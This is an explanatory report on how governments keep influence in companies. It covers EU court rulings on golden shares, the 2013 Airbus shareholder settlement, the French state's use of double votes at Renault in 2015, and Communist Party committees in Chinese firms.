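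The Court found in 2007 that Germany had broken the rules on the free movement of capital. It said that the voting limit or the 20% blocking minority alone might help or harm any shareholder, but together they gave the two governments considerable influence for a smaller investment than general law would require. Germany argued that the law protected workers, minority shareholders and jobs. The Court rejected this argument because Germany had not explained why any of these aims required public authorities to have a stronger position than their shares would give them.

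Germany then repealed the voting limit and the appointment rights but kept the 20% blocking minority. The Commission considered this insufficient and went back to the Court to seek fines, but the Court refused in October 2013 (European Court of Justice, 2013). According to Hamilton's (2013) summary, the Court had condemned the blocking minority in 2007 only in combination with the voting limit, so repealing the limit was enough. The Court also refused to consider a complaint about Volkswagen's own articles of association, which contained similar rules.

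Lower Saxony kept its veto at Volkswagen, so the Associated Press' *EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen* was correct in practice when it reported that the Court had upheld the law. But the Court only had to decide whether Germany had obeyed the earlier judgment, not whether a 20% blocking minority would be lawful if challenged on its own.

### Did the Court go too far into company law?

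In both the Volkswagen and Dutch rulings, the court objected to influence out of proportion to investment. Taken literally, that objection could threaten many ordinary arrangements, such as extra votes for founders or limits on how many votes anyone may cast. Countries differ on which of these they allow. Zumbansen and Saam's *The ECJ, Volkswagen and European Corporate Law* linked the Volkswagen ruling to a reshaping of Europe's national forms of capitalism.

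There is also a democratic objection. *Turn of the Tide*, an article on the June 2002 judgments, argued that the Court had severely cut back the member states' power to regulate market transactions for themselves, on a politically sensitive issue over which the EU's institutions and governments were deadlocked. On this view, judges settled a question that legislators had been unable to resolve. The judges also had little evidence about real investors. Even in 2005, Oxera found little direct research on the economic effects of special rights.

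The best reply is that the Court was dealing with privileges that states had created for themselves. The German parliament had passed a special law for Volkswagen, and the Dutch government had written its vetoes into the articles of KPN and TPG while selling the companies. A founder, by contrast, negotiates extra votes with private investors. Sander (2008), in *Case C-112/05, European Commission v. Federal Republic of Germany*, thought the Volkswagen result was proper but called the ruling a missed opportunity.

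This reply is convincing for golden shares, but the right outcome is less clear when a general law gives extra votes to every long-term shareholder, including the state. A government that buys ordinary shares and uses only the votes attached to them faces much less legal risk, because its influence matches its investment.

### Why defence shares escaped, and what Brexit changed

On its face, the special share in BAE Systems is harder to defend than the one in BAA, because its limit applies only to foreigners, while BAA's 15% limit applied to everybody. The Court lets a government rely on general public interests only if its rules treat its own nationals and other EU citizens alike. A limit based on nationality can therefore be justified only by an exception written into the treaties.

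One such exception covers public security. Another, now Article 346, lets a member state take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests connected with producing or trading in arms, so long as those measures don't harm competition in non-military products. This leaves more to the government's judgment than the usual test does. Britain relied on an earlier version, Article 223, when it defended the foreign ownership cap at Rolls-Royce in 1989. The exception suits BAE, which mainly makes military equipment, better than Rolls-Royce, which also makes engines for airliners.

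The Court never ruled on the golden shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce, because the Commission did not bring a case. Writing the day after the BAA judgment, Davies (2003) saw little chance that the Commission would pursue such defence firms. The shares therefore survived partly because of the treaty and partly because the Commission chose other targets.

Since the post-Brexit transition ended in December 2020, the Commission has been unable to sue Britain over a new golden share. Ministers could now create one like BAA's without satisfying the Court's test. Britain's trade agreement with the EU still limits them somewhat, because it includes promises about the treatment of investors, but it has a security exception, and arbitrators settle disputes under it. Brexit has made little visible difference at BAE, because the rules on foreign shareholders and directors predate it and have hardly changed.

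### What governments did after losing

Most member states formally abolished their golden shares. Benjamin Werner, whose research ECGI cites, found that governments complied more readily if they already had another way to protect the same interests. France could give up its share in Elf because it already screened foreign investment in energy. Britain gave up shares in water and electricity companies that regulators supervised. Germany and Italy had no comparable fallback and resisted for longer. Italy later gave itself wide "golden powers" over strategic companies. Portugal and Greece abolished their golden shares as a condition of international rescue loans.

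In France and Britain, the rulings removed one instrument but left the state with others. The EU has since encouraged governments to screen foreign investment. On 11 December 2025, its negotiators reached a provisional agreement to make screening compulsory in every member state, including for some purchases that foreign investors make through EU subsidiaries. The agreement did not relax the case law on golden shares. In its 2026 briefing, ECGI concluded that golden shares remain possible only in tightly limited forms, and that nobody yet knows whether the newer ones, which governments justify by national security, would pass the Court's test.

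## How did France, Germany and Spain keep influence over Airbus?

France, Germany and Spain each own ordinary shares in Airbus and have agreed to vote together on certain matters. Each also has a separate contract with the company that protects its own sensitive military work. Most of this arrangement dates from 2013. It replaced a pact under which France and Germany shared out the top jobs and could veto important decisions.

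### A company built on parity

The French, German and British governments set up Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and Spain joined a year later, according to the House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee (2007). In 1999 French and German leaders announced a full merger of their aerospace companies, which Cafébabel's *EADS* describes as a reaction to Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas. In July 2000 Germany's DASA, France's Aerospatiale-Matra and Spain's CASA merged to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), which later took the name of its largest business, Airbus.

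The French state held its EADS shares through a company, Sogepa, and pooled them with those of the media group Lagardère in a joint vehicle, Sogeade. The German state at first held no shares and relied on the car maker DaimlerChrysler, later Daimler, to represent its interests, as CBS News' *German government to take stake in plane maker EADS* explains. By the end of 2011, the French state had about 15% of EADS and Lagardère about 7.5%, which together matched the 22.35% on the German side. Spain's state holding company, SEPI, had 5.45%.

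France had less power than its stake suggested, because Lagardère held the combined voting rights, according to Space War. *Les faiblesses de l’État actionnaire d’entreprises industrielles de défense* (2013), by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found that the controls had quickly proved unsuitable and that relations between the state and Lagardère were unbalanced. The auditors advised the state not to accept fewer rights than its shares carry without very good reasons, and the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 26117* shows that they gave EADS as an example. The arrangement had the opposite effect to a golden share, which gives a state more power than its capital would.

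EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. The head of Airbus reported to the chief executive of the other nationality, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. FlightGlobal reported that EADS had always duplicated key functions, staff and facilities to keep the two countries equal, and the company had a second headquarters in Munich.

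### The A380 crisis

In June 2006 Airbus announced a second six-month delay to its A380. EADS lost a quarter of its market value on 14 June, according to the Assemblée nationale. EADS's French co-chief executive, Noël Forgeard, and the German head of Airbus, Gustav Humbert, resigned at the start of July. Airbus brought in 62.6% of EADS's revenue that year, according to the French Sénat, so its problems affected the whole group.

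The immediate cause of the delay was that cables made in Hamburg did not fit the aircraft in Toulouse, because German and French engineers had used different versions of the same design software. National parity may have made it easier for the factories to keep working separately, though it didn't directly cause the mistake. The weak dollar, which also helped push Airbus into a loss in 2006, would have hurt the company under any form of governance.

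There is better evidence that parity slowed the response. IndustryWeek's *French Government Wants Action On EADS* reported that the French finance minister was discussing changes to EADS's shareholding and management with Lagardère, while the transport minister wanted to keep the Franco-German pact on management. A senior German member of parliament also insisted on keeping it. Business Recorder reported that when Airbus then planned 10,000 job cuts, politicians fought over how to divide them among France, Germany, Britain and Spain.

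EADS had two chief executives, one French and one German, until July 2007, and moving to one took the involvement of Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy. Mallinder (2007) wrote just before the two leaders met that the power-sharing pact had hindered decision-making. The new structure still balanced French and German leadership. Louis Gallois, the French co-chief executive, became sole head of EADS, and Tom Enders, his German counterpart, ran Airbus and reported to him.

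The two governments still worried about a takeover. According to Mediapart, the options under discussion included a golden share for each of them, a right for existing shareholders to approve any new shareholder, and a "poison pill" to deter hostile bidders.

### Why the merger with BAE failed

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems confirmed that they were discussing a merger. EADS's shareholders would have owned 60% of the combined group and BAE's 40%. The companies proposed a special share for each of the British, French and German governments, to replace both Britain's special share in BAE and the EADS pact.

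EADS and BAE Systems abandoned their merger talks in October 2012. According to The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012), Germany reportedly feared that the merged group would sideline it, while Britain was concerned about undue state influence.

It was hard to satisfy both Germany and Britain. Under a 60:40 split, France's 15% of EADS would have become 9% of the new group, while Germany still had no direct stake and Daimler wanted to sell. Germany could have bought shares to match France, but that would have increased state ownership, which was Britain's concern. Equal special shares would have given the three governments the same vetoes, but only France would have had a large block of ordinary votes.

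### The settlement of 2012–13

In December 2012 the main shareholders agreed to end the pact of 2000. EADS (2012) announced that France and Germany would each hold about 12% and Spain about 4%, and that Daimler and Lagardère would be free to leave. No shareholder or group of directors would have a veto. Enders, by then chief executive of EADS, said that managers would run the company "without any outside interference from specific shareholders".

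Germany had to buy its stake, and its state development bank, KfW, planned to acquire 10.2% from Daimler and other investors. EADS intended to buy back and cancel up to 15% of its shares. Cancelling the full 15% would raise KfW's stake to 12%, but if the buyback was smaller, Germany would have to buy more shares, according to KfW (2013). France agreed to put its extra 3% into a Dutch foundation without voting rights, as DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012) reported. Spain was allowed to sell up to 1.15% early to bring its stake close to 4% (EADS, 2013). The new articles of association took effect on 2 April 2013.

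Airbus' *Report of the Board of Directors* (2022) summarises the contract that now binds the three states. France and Germany must each stay as close as reasonably possible to 12% of the votes, and Spain to 4%. Each has a right of first refusal if another sells. Their joint holding must stay below 30%, because Dutch law requires shareholders who act together and reach that level to bid for the whole company. If the three states go over the limit, they have 30 days to get back under it.

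The contract gives the states no right to designate directors or take part in governing the company, but it commits them to vote against any change to the articles of association unless France and Germany both support it.

This commitment gives France and Germany more power than the announcement suggested. At the end of 2021 the three states held 25.93% of the shares. Changing a few provisions of the articles requires 75% of the votes cast, so the states can block those changes even if every other shareholder is in favour. Other changes require two-thirds. The states can block these too if turnout is below about 78% of the shares, because their 25.93% is then more than a third of the votes cast. Either France or Germany can trigger a joint vote against a change, so each has something close to a golden share's veto over the company's constitution, although the veto is not attached to any share.

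### The 15% limit on everyone else

The articles also bar any other shareholder, or group acting together, from holding more than 15% of Airbus. Unlike BAE's 15% limit, which applies only to foreigners, this one applies to all nationalities. The three states are exempt as a group because they already held more than 15% together when the rule took effect. France also has its own exemption, which it would lose if it left the states' agreement without good cause.

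Under Airbus' *Proposed Articles of Association (Post-Conversion)* (2015), the company enforces the limit by sending a disposal notice to any shareholder who exceeds it. The notice immediately suspends the votes and dividends on the excess shares. If the shareholder doesn't remedy the breach within 14 days, the suspension extends to all of that shareholder's shares, and Airbus can transfer the excess to a Dutch foundation. The shareholder receives certificates that carry the dividends but no votes. The foundation votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Once it has held the shares for more than six months, it must sell them as soon as possible, and it must start selling earlier if its holding reaches 15% of the capital.

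A bidder can escape the limit by making a public offer that brings its holding to at least 80% of the capital. France and Germany own about 22% between them, so they can stop a full takeover if both keep their shares.

### National defence companies

France and Germany wanted closer control over military work than over airliners. Airbus therefore put certain sensitive French assets into one subsidiary and sensitive German activities into another, a separation lawyers call ring-fencing. It also signed a security agreement with each state. Spain got its own agreement in February 2021.

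| State | Say over directors | When the state may act | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | May approve or reject three outside directors of the French defence company | Cases including a third party acquiring more than 15% of Airbus, or Airbus considering a sale of its ballistic missile companies | Use a veto, then an option to buy the missile companies; oppose any transfer of their shares |
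| Germany | May approve or reject three outside members of the German company's supervisory board | Airbus wants to sell the sensitive activities outside the group or Germany, move them abroad or give them up | Buy them |
| Spain | None that Airbus has disclosed | Airbus wants to sell the sensitive assets outside the group or Spain | Buy them first |

The French missile rights cover part of the country's nuclear deterrent. According to *Airbus Group*, from the campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb, Airbus works on French nuclear missiles through two joint ventures, ArianeGroup and MBDA. France also obtained a say over Airbus's stake in Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Rafale fighter. Under a 90-year pact of June 2013, which the Assemblée nationale mentions, Airbus must consult the state on how to vote its Dassault shares, and the state has the right to make the first offer if Airbus sells them.

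Germany's rights extend to relocation, which BAE's special share does not cover. If Airbus decides to move sensitive work out of Germany, the government can buy the business. This right is useful only if the government is willing to pay for the business and can find someone to run it.

The security agreements also require two of the three outside directors at each national defence company to sit on the board of Airbus itself, which has at most twelve members. France and Germany can therefore each reject candidates for two seats, or a third of a full board between them. The company chooses the candidates, and the governments cannot propose any. Candidates may not be employees of the company or have a significant continuing professional relationship with it.

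The three states have also agreed to support one another's board candidates. If the board fails to nominate a director required by a security agreement, all three must do their best to get that person appointed. If the French or German agreement ended, that state's shareholding body would propose two directors instead, and the other states would back them. France and Germany have agreed to vote for one independent Spanish director whom SEPI may propose. But the three states cannot impose a director by themselves, because a candidate without the board's backing needs two-thirds of the votes at a meeting representing at least half of the capital.

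### Did the change help Airbus?

The states gave up their vetoes over business decisions and their formal division of the top jobs. They kept the means to block a takeover, protect the articles of association and stop military assets from leaving their territory. This seems a reasonable bargain for a company that earned 70% of its revenue from commercial aircraft in 2025, because a dispute over missiles no longer has to become a dispute over who runs the airliner business. It works because the two businesses can be separated. An AGI developer would be harder to divide if its military and civilian customers used the same model.

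Airbus's good results since 2013 are weak evidence that its new governance works. Revenue rose from €56.5 billion in 2012 to €73.4 billion in 2025, or about 2% a year before adjusting for inflation. Airbus (2026) reported a net profit of €5.2 billion for 2025, up from €4.2 billion in 2024, and deliveries of 793 commercial aircraft.

Several other causes could explain these results. Airbus launched its best-selling airliner, the A320neo, in December 2010, while the old pact was still in force. Its only large rival, Boeing, had to stop deliveries of the competing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. Airbus had also switched to a single chief executive six years before the settlement. The reform probably saved some money and time by ending duplication, such as the second headquarters in Munich, but FlightGlobal wrote at the time that it was unlikely to change daily management dramatically.

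### Nationality still matters in 2026

The three states' holdings have barely changed. Airbus's *Information Notice* (2026) puts France and Germany at 11% each, Spain at 4% and the free float at 74% at the end of 2025. After the shareholders' meeting of April 2026, the twelve directors included four Germans, three French citizens and one Spaniard, Amparo Moraleda. She replaced René Obermann, a German, as chair on 1 October, as Airbus (2026) had announced in the spring.

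Airbus has no formal national quotas, but people still track the nationalities of its executives. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Airbus*, noted that Germans now run commercial aircraft, defence and space, finance and human resources, which had revived a debate in France about whether the balance was shifting towards Germany. Atlantico's *Airbus : Lars Wagner, l'Allemand qui pourrait succéder à Faury* (2026) named Wagner, the German head of commercial aircraft, as the favourite to replace the French chief executive, Guillaume Faury, in 2027. France cannot veto that choice as a shareholder, but it remains an important customer whose objections the board would have to consider.

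Shared ownership of Airbus has not made France, Germany and Spain agree on what to build. Their joint fighter project, the Future Combat Air System, collapsed in 2026, and by July Airbus was looking for new partners, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Defense Boss Seeks ‘Significant Positioning’ On Future Fighter*. Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026) reported that in October Airbus was considering the rival project of Britain, Japan and Italy. BAE Systems is the British partner in that project.

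## What happened when the French state used its votes against Renault's board?

In April 2015 the French state voted down a proposal by the carmaker Renault's board to keep one vote per share. The state's share of the votes was therefore due to rise from about 18% to 28%, although it planned to own no more of the company than before. Renault's Japanese partner, Nissan, objected. Eight months later the state accepted a cap on its votes in routine matters, and Renault gave up much of its say over Nissan.

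### The agency that holds the shares

The Agence des participations de l'État (APE) manages the French state's shareholdings. The government created it in September 2004, a year after a working group chaired by René Barbier de La Serre criticised the state as an owner. According to the Cour des comptes' *L'État actionnaire* (2017), the group complained that the state confused its roles, gave managers unclear instructions and interfered too much in running companies. A separate agency was meant to act as shareholder and leave regulation and purchasing to others.

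However, APE works under the authority of the economy and finance minister, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 28* (2025) records, so a minister can order it to buy shares or vote a particular way. In late 2024 it held direct stakes in 85 companies, ten of them listed, with a total value of €179 billion, according to the Sénat. The Sénat expected the state to spend €400 million in 2026 on buying the supercomputer business of the technology group Atos.

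An ordinance of August 2014 changed how the state appoints directors. Chatillon (2016) explained in a Senate committee opinion, *Participations financières de l'État*, that the old rules had left the state with less influence than a private shareholder would have had. The ordinance ended special rules on the size of boards and the length of directors' terms, and brought appointments closer to ordinary company law, under which shareholders elect directors. It also let the state propose people from outside the civil service. Half of the 92 directors the state appointed in the year before Chatillon's November 2016 report were not public officials.

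### Double votes by default

The Florange law of March 2014 is named after a town in Lorraine where ArcelorMittal had shut down its blast furnaces. One provision gives two votes to every fully paid share in a listed company that the same owner has held in registered form for at least two years. Louis Gallois, the former head of EADS, had recommended something similar in a report on French industry. The provision was meant to reward patient shareholders with more weight against short-term investors.

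French companies could already grant double votes with a two-thirds majority, and several did, including the aerospace group Safran. The law's main effect was to make double votes the default. A company now needs a two-thirds majority to avoid them, so just over a third of the votes cast can keep them in place.

The state gained a lot from this change because it seldom sells within two years. It could even sell shares without losing influence. The state was legally required to hold a third of the energy company GDF Suez, later renamed Engie, but the Florange law let it meet that requirement in votes instead of capital. By mid-2015 the state had reduced its stake to 32.76%, knowing that double votes would bring its voting share back above a third the following April, according to the Senate finance report *Compte d'affectation spéciale : participations financières de l'État* (de Montgolfier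 and Vincent, 2015).

Most companies with a state shareholder accepted double votes. At Orange, the telecoms company, a minority investor proposed an opt-out and won only 43.3% of the votes. Air France's board proposed one too, and the state spent €42 million on extra shares to help defeat it. The worst conflict was at Renault.

### Why 15% could become 30%

Renault had rescued Nissan in 1999 and owned 43.4% of it by 2015. Nissan and the French state each owned 15% of Renault. But French law presumes that anyone with more than 40% of a company controls it, and stops a company from voting shares in its parent, so Nissan could not vote its Renault shares.

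The table shows how double votes would change the balance if Renault had 100 shares and only the state qualified for them.

| Holder | Shares | Votes at one per share | Votes if the state's count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| French state | 15 | 15 (17.6%) | 30 (30%) |
| Nissan | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 70 | 70 (82.4%) | 70 (70%) |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 100 |

Renault (2015) gave the real figures as 17.8% before the change and 28% after it. The second figure is below 30% because other long-term shareholders would also get double votes. If the holders of another 7 shares in the table qualified, the state would have 30 votes out of 107, or 28%.

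Renault's board said the existing imbalance had lasted for almost 15 years only because the partners trusted each other, and that double votes would make it worse. Daimler, another partner in the alliance, was also worried. The board therefore proposed that shareholders vote to opt out of double votes at their meeting on 30 April 2015. The state's representatives on the board opposed this.

### Buying enough votes to win

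On 8 April the state announced it was buying up to 14 million Renault shares, or 4.73% of the company, which would raise its stake from 15% to about 19.7%. Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, said the purchase would promote a "long-term kind of capitalism" (Reuters' *France raises Renault stake to ensure long-term control* (2015)). The next day he said the state did not expect to keep so many shares in the long term (Reuters' *State does not plan to keep extra Renault shares* (2015)).

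The new shares carried one vote each because the state had only just bought them. They raised its share of all the votes that shareholders could cast from 17.8% to 23.2%. To block the opt-out, the state needed just over a third of the votes actually cast. With 17.8%, it could have done this alone only if turnout was below about 53%, but with 23.2% it could do so at any turnout below about 70%.

Turnout was 72.5%, one of the highest for years. Renault told Just Auto that the state had 32.6% of the votes at the meeting, slightly less than a third. Other shareholders with about 7% voted with it, and the opt-out failed with 60.53% in favour. About 90% of the votes not held by the state supported the board, though Renault put the figure at more than 92%.

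De Montgolfier and Vincent thought the opt-out would probably have failed narrowly even if the state had not bought the 14 million shares. They are right if the previous owners would not have voted, because support would then have been about 65.7%, a point short of two-thirds. But the opt-out would have passed if the owners of a little over a third of those shares had voted with the board. Nearly two-thirds of the shares that the state didn't own were voted at the meeting, and most of them supported the board. If the 14 million shares had been voted in the same proportions, the opt-out would have passed by a fraction of a point. The purchase was probably decisive, and at the very least it made the state almost sure to win a vote that could have gone either way.

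The shares cost €1.258 billion, or €89.86 each, including fees. The state hoped to resell them by the end of 2015 and insured itself against a fall in the price. It bought options from Deutsche Bank to sell the shares at €76.73, and in exchange gave up any gain above €93.79. When the Volkswagen emissions scandal hit car makers' shares that September, Renault's fell to €62.18. The state collected cash from the bank under the options but kept the shares.

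### Nissan's price for peace

Nissan had a strong case for more influence. In 2014 it produced 62% of the alliance's vehicles and contributed €1.56 billion of Renault's €2 billion consolidated profit. But its lack of votes predated the dispute. As de Montgolfier and Vincent pointed out, the state owned 25.9% of Renault when Nissan took its non-voting 15% stake, so Nissan had once accepted a much larger state holding.

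Company insiders and French officials told Reuters that the government acted partly because it feared the "Nissanisation" of Renault under Carlos Ghosn, who ran both companies, according to The Fiscal Times. Nissan feared interference from the French government. That autumn, Frost and Guillaume (2015) reported in *Renault-Nissan boardroom fight masks French merger push* that Macron was pressing Ghosn to merge the companies fully on the government's terms, which probably did not reassure Nissan.

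Japanese law gave Nissan its bargaining power, because Renault would have lost its votes in Nissan if Nissan had raised its stake in Renault to 25%. The alliance agreement prevented Nissan from buying more shares, so Nissan threatened to leave the agreement unless the parties reached a deal by 11 December, according to Mediapart's *Renault-Nissan peace deal dilutes French state's power*.

Renault's board approved a settlement that day. The state kept its double votes from April 2016 but agreed to a cap of 17.9% on its votes at ordinary annual meetings, rising to 20% if turnout was unusually high. Renault (2015) listed the decisions to which the cap would not apply:

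- dividends
- the appointment and dismissal of the state's representatives on the board
- the sale of more than half of Renault's assets
- deals with related parties that the state's representatives had not approved

The cap would also stop applying if someone made a takeover bid for Renault, if any shareholder passed 15%, if Nissan's shares gained voting rights or if the partners changed their alliance agreement.

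The state therefore got a veto over the matters it cared about most, because with 28% of the votes it could block any resolution that needed a two-thirds majority unless turnout was above 84%. This veto was close to what a golden share provides, but it came from a general law that applied to every long-term shareholder.

Renault made many of the concessions in the settlement. It promised not to oppose Nissan's board on the appointment, dismissal or pay of Nissan's directors, and not to support shareholder motions that the board had not approved. If Renault or the state broke the new undertakings, Nissan could raise its stake in Renault to 25% or more. The state now had more power inside a company with less power over Nissan, which earned most of Renault's profit. Nissan (2015) said that the agreement secured its operating autonomy.

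Renault's shares fell 5.3% on the day of the announcement. The fall doesn't isolate the cost of state influence, because some investors were disappointed not to get a full merger.

### After the settlement

The state soon found that its votes did not let it control Ghosn's pay, which it had often criticised. In April 2016, 54.12% of the votes at Renault's annual meeting went against his pay for 2015 (Renault, 2016). The vote was advisory, and the board upheld the pay.

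The state sold the 14 million shares in November 2017, almost two years later than planned. Renault bought a tenth of them to offer to its employees (Renault, 2017). The sale raised about €1.2 billion and brought the state's stake back to 15% (Gardner Business Media's *France Cuts Stake in Renault to 15%*), so the state recovered most of what it had spent, before counting dividends and the money from Deutsche Bank.

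In May 2019 Fiat Chrysler proposed a merger of equals with Renault, which would have roughly halved the state's percentage stake. The government was open to the merger but wanted guarantees on French jobs and explicit support from Nissan. When Renault's board met in early June, the state asked it to postpone the decision so that ministers could talk to the Japanese side. Fiat Chrysler withdrew its offer within hours and blamed political conditions in France. The state had not vetoed the merger, but a bidder that doubts a government's intentions may treat a request for more time as a refusal. Fiat Chrysler later merged with PSA, the maker of Peugeot, in which the French state was also a shareholder.

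Nissan finally got its votes in 2023, when Renault cut its voting stake in Nissan to 15%. Many Renault shares still carry double votes. At the 2025 annual meeting, 213.9 million shares carried 307.8 million votes, according to Renault Group (2025), so about 94 million shares must have had a second vote. The state's 15% accounts for only about 44 million of these, so other long-term shareholders now benefit as well.

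The state still owns 15% of Renault and will have the decisive say in choosing its next chair, according to Mestayer (2026) in *Renault : Alexis Kohler brigue la présidence du conseil d'administration*. Alexis Kohler, who was seeking the post in September 2026, ran Macron's private office at the economy ministry during the 2015 dispute.

### Patient owner or difficult partner?

Macron defended the state's conduct in parliament in May 2015. He said that a long-term shareholder supports companies when they are doing badly, and that double votes let the state use its full influence to defend a long-term strategy, as it had done at Renault for seventy years (Assemblée nationale's *Stratégie industrielle*). The state's loan of about €3 billion to Renault during the financial crisis in 2009, which the company repaid early, gives this some support. De Montgolfier and Vincent argued that the state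 had only protected its rights and that its long presence had not prevented the alliance with Nissan.

The way the state won the vote weakens this defence. The law was meant to reward patient shareholders. The state had been one with its original 15%, but it kept the law in place at Renault with the help of a further 4.73% that it had bought three weeks earlier and intended to sell within months.

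The Cour des comptes was more critical. It found that the state had bought the shares without telling Renault's managers, its board or Nissan, although the 1999 alliance had provided for a limit on the state's stake in return for Nissan having no votes. The auditors thought the state had reduced its own room for manoeuvre, because it then had to negotiate for months and accept a cap that kept its votes on ordinary matters at their earlier level. This judgment seems slightly harsh, since the state also gained a lasting veto over major decisions. But the auditors were right about the secrecy, which badly damaged trust. The state could have openly opposed the opt-out and sought other shareholders' support, although it might well have lost.

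The evidence that the dispute caused the alliance's later troubles is weaker. According to a commentary published at the time by the business school INSEAD, Nissan valued its relationship with Renault but did not trust the French state (INSEAD Knowledge). Ghosn, whom Japanese prosecutors arrested in 2018 over alleged financial misconduct that he denies, traces his downfall to the 2015 boardroom fight, according to Arab News, but he has an obvious interest in a political explanation. Nissan had also outgrown Renault by then and would probably have demanded a more equal relationship eventually, whatever the state did.

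The Cour des comptes saw a wider problem in how little influence the state often got from its large stakes. In September 2016 the train maker Alstom announced that it would close its Belfort site, although the state held 20% of the votes through borrowed shares. Alstom reversed the decision only after the state and the national railway, SNCF, made costly promises to buy trains. Majority ownership did not guarantee good supervision either. The state controlled the nuclear company Areva, which lost nearly €9.5 billion between 2010 and 2016. APE had warned of the problems several times, but ministers were slow to act.

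The auditors wanted APE to become autonomous and the state to hold shares only where nothing else would protect its interests. They asked whether the state should remain a leading shareholder in car makers indefinitely. David Azéma, a former head of APE, went further, writing for the Institut Montaigne that the roles of state and shareholder were incompatible by nature. He had once believed that better legal tools and more professional staff could reconcile them. The Renault case supports part of his argument. APE handled the share purchase competently, including the insurance against a falling share price, but that did not settle what the state wanted from Renault or how much of the alliance it was willing to risk. In November 2025 a committee of the Sénat was still asking the government for a clearer policy on when to own shares in industrial companies outside defence.

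## How does the Communist Party exercise power inside Chinese companies?

The Chinese Communist Party exercises power inside companies through its own organisations, usually called Party committees, which are separate from the board of directors and don't depend on owning shares. In state-owned firms the committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and the Party chooses the senior managers. Committees in private firms have much weaker formal powers. Since 2020 state funds have also bought stakes of about 1% in the Chinese units of several internet companies. These stakes, known as special management shares, come with a board seat or vetoes.

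### The committee and the board

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members. The Party has about 100 million members, so most sizeable companies have enough. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for Party organisations in both private and state-owned companies, and requires each company to give them the conditions they need to operate.

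For state-owned companies, Article 170 adds that the Party committee discusses major business matters. Party regulations published in January 2020 require this discussion to take place before the board or the managers decide. Suppose a state-owned steelmaker wants to buy a mine. Its managers draft a proposal and take it to the Party committee. If the committee supports it, the proposal goes to the board, which votes on it under ordinary company law. If the committee objects, the board will probably never vote on it.

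The board still formally makes the decision, but the same people often sit on both the board and the Party committee. Under the 2020 regulations, the chairman of the board should generally also be the Party secretary, who heads the committee. A chairman who has already backed a deal as Party secretary is unlikely to oppose it at the board meeting.

The Party's control over careers probably matters even more. Lin and Milhaupt (2021) explain in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* that the Party decides on senior appointments in state-owned firms, as it does in other organisations throughout China. SASAC, the government commission that holds the state's shares in the largest industrial groups, appoints, rotates and pays their top executives in consultation with Party bodies. An executive whose next job depends on the Party has good reason to follow its wishes without being told to.

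Outside investors can't easily see these ties. A co-author of Lin and Milhaupt's study told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that investors would get material information about the Party's influence if companies disclosed who holds both company and Party posts.

### Committees in private firms

The Party's organisation department reported that 1.877 million non-state firms, or 73.1% of the total, had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. The percentage is misleading because it implies a total of about 2.6 million firms, whereas Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China had more than 27 million private companies. By his figure, only about 7% had a Party organisation. Most of the others were presumably too small to have the three Party members needed to form one.

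The Party's constitution gives Party committees in private firms a fairly modest role. They are supposed to promote Party policy, see that the company obeys the law, lead its trade union and support its healthy development. The constitution does not entitle them to discuss an acquisition before the board does.

The Party has pressed for a larger presence inside companies. In September 2018 the securities regulator issued a new governance code that required listed companies to establish Party organisations, according to the shareholder advisory firm Glass Lewis. In December 2019 the Party's Central Committee and the cabinet called on private firms to set up Party committees. Lin and Milhaupt describe this as the first such call.

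### What companies wrote into their articles

In 2015 the Party told state-owned firms to write its role into their articles of association, a policy known as "party-building". The government was encouraging private investors to buy into these firms, and the Party wanted to keep its influence. In 2017 SASAC issued a template with ten provisions. Some were symbolic, such as a commitment to follow the Party's constitution. Others gave the firm's Party committee a part in decisions or appointments.

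Lin and Milhaupt searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies with renminbi shares listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Between 2015 and 2018, 87% of the firms under central government control and 91% of those under local governments added party-building provisions to their articles. So did 143 of the 2,438 private firms, or just under 6%, although the policy didn't apply to them. The table shows how often the amended articles included particular provisions.

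| Provision | State-owned firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

These percentages exclude companies that changed nothing. Across the whole sample, about two-thirds of state-owned firms but only about 2% of private firms promised that the board would consult the committee first.

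Shareholders had to approve these changes, and they didn't always do so. Tianjin Real Estate Development put its amendment to a vote in January 2017 and fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. SASAC then temporarily suspended amendments at firms where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Tianjin Real Estate Development tried again in May, and the amendment passed almost unanimously. Large outside shareholders seem to have slowed the policy elsewhere too. A state-owned firm was about two percentage points less likely to amend its articles when its second to tenth largest shareholders together held ten percentage points more of its shares. State-owned firms with a second listing in Hong Kong or abroad were no less likely to amend their articles, but they adopted about one fewer of the ten provisions.

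Among private firms, those with political connections were the most willing to amend their articles. Of the firms that did so, 64% had a director or chief executive who had held a fairly senior government or Party post, compared with 47% of the rest. After controlling for other differences, such a connection raised the probability of an amendment by almost three percentage points, a large increase given the average of 6%.

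Lin and Milhaupt conclude that the state has less control over state-owned firms, and more influence over private ones, than people assume. They think most private firms' charter amendments signaled loyalty and gave the Party little real power, but that it would be a serious mistake to dismiss the policy as empty rhetoric.

The study's evidence on state-owned firms supports only a mild version of the first claim, since about nine in ten complied within four years. The variation in what they adopted is stronger evidence, because a firm that wanted only to please officials could have copied the whole template. Few of the 113 state-owned firms that hadn't amended their articles appeared to be following the template anyway. Only three had a rule of consulting the committee first, and 14 had a chairman who was also Party secretary. But these figures come from public documents, which would not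 show private conversations between a chairman and a Party official. The data also end a year before the Party's call to private firms in December 2019.

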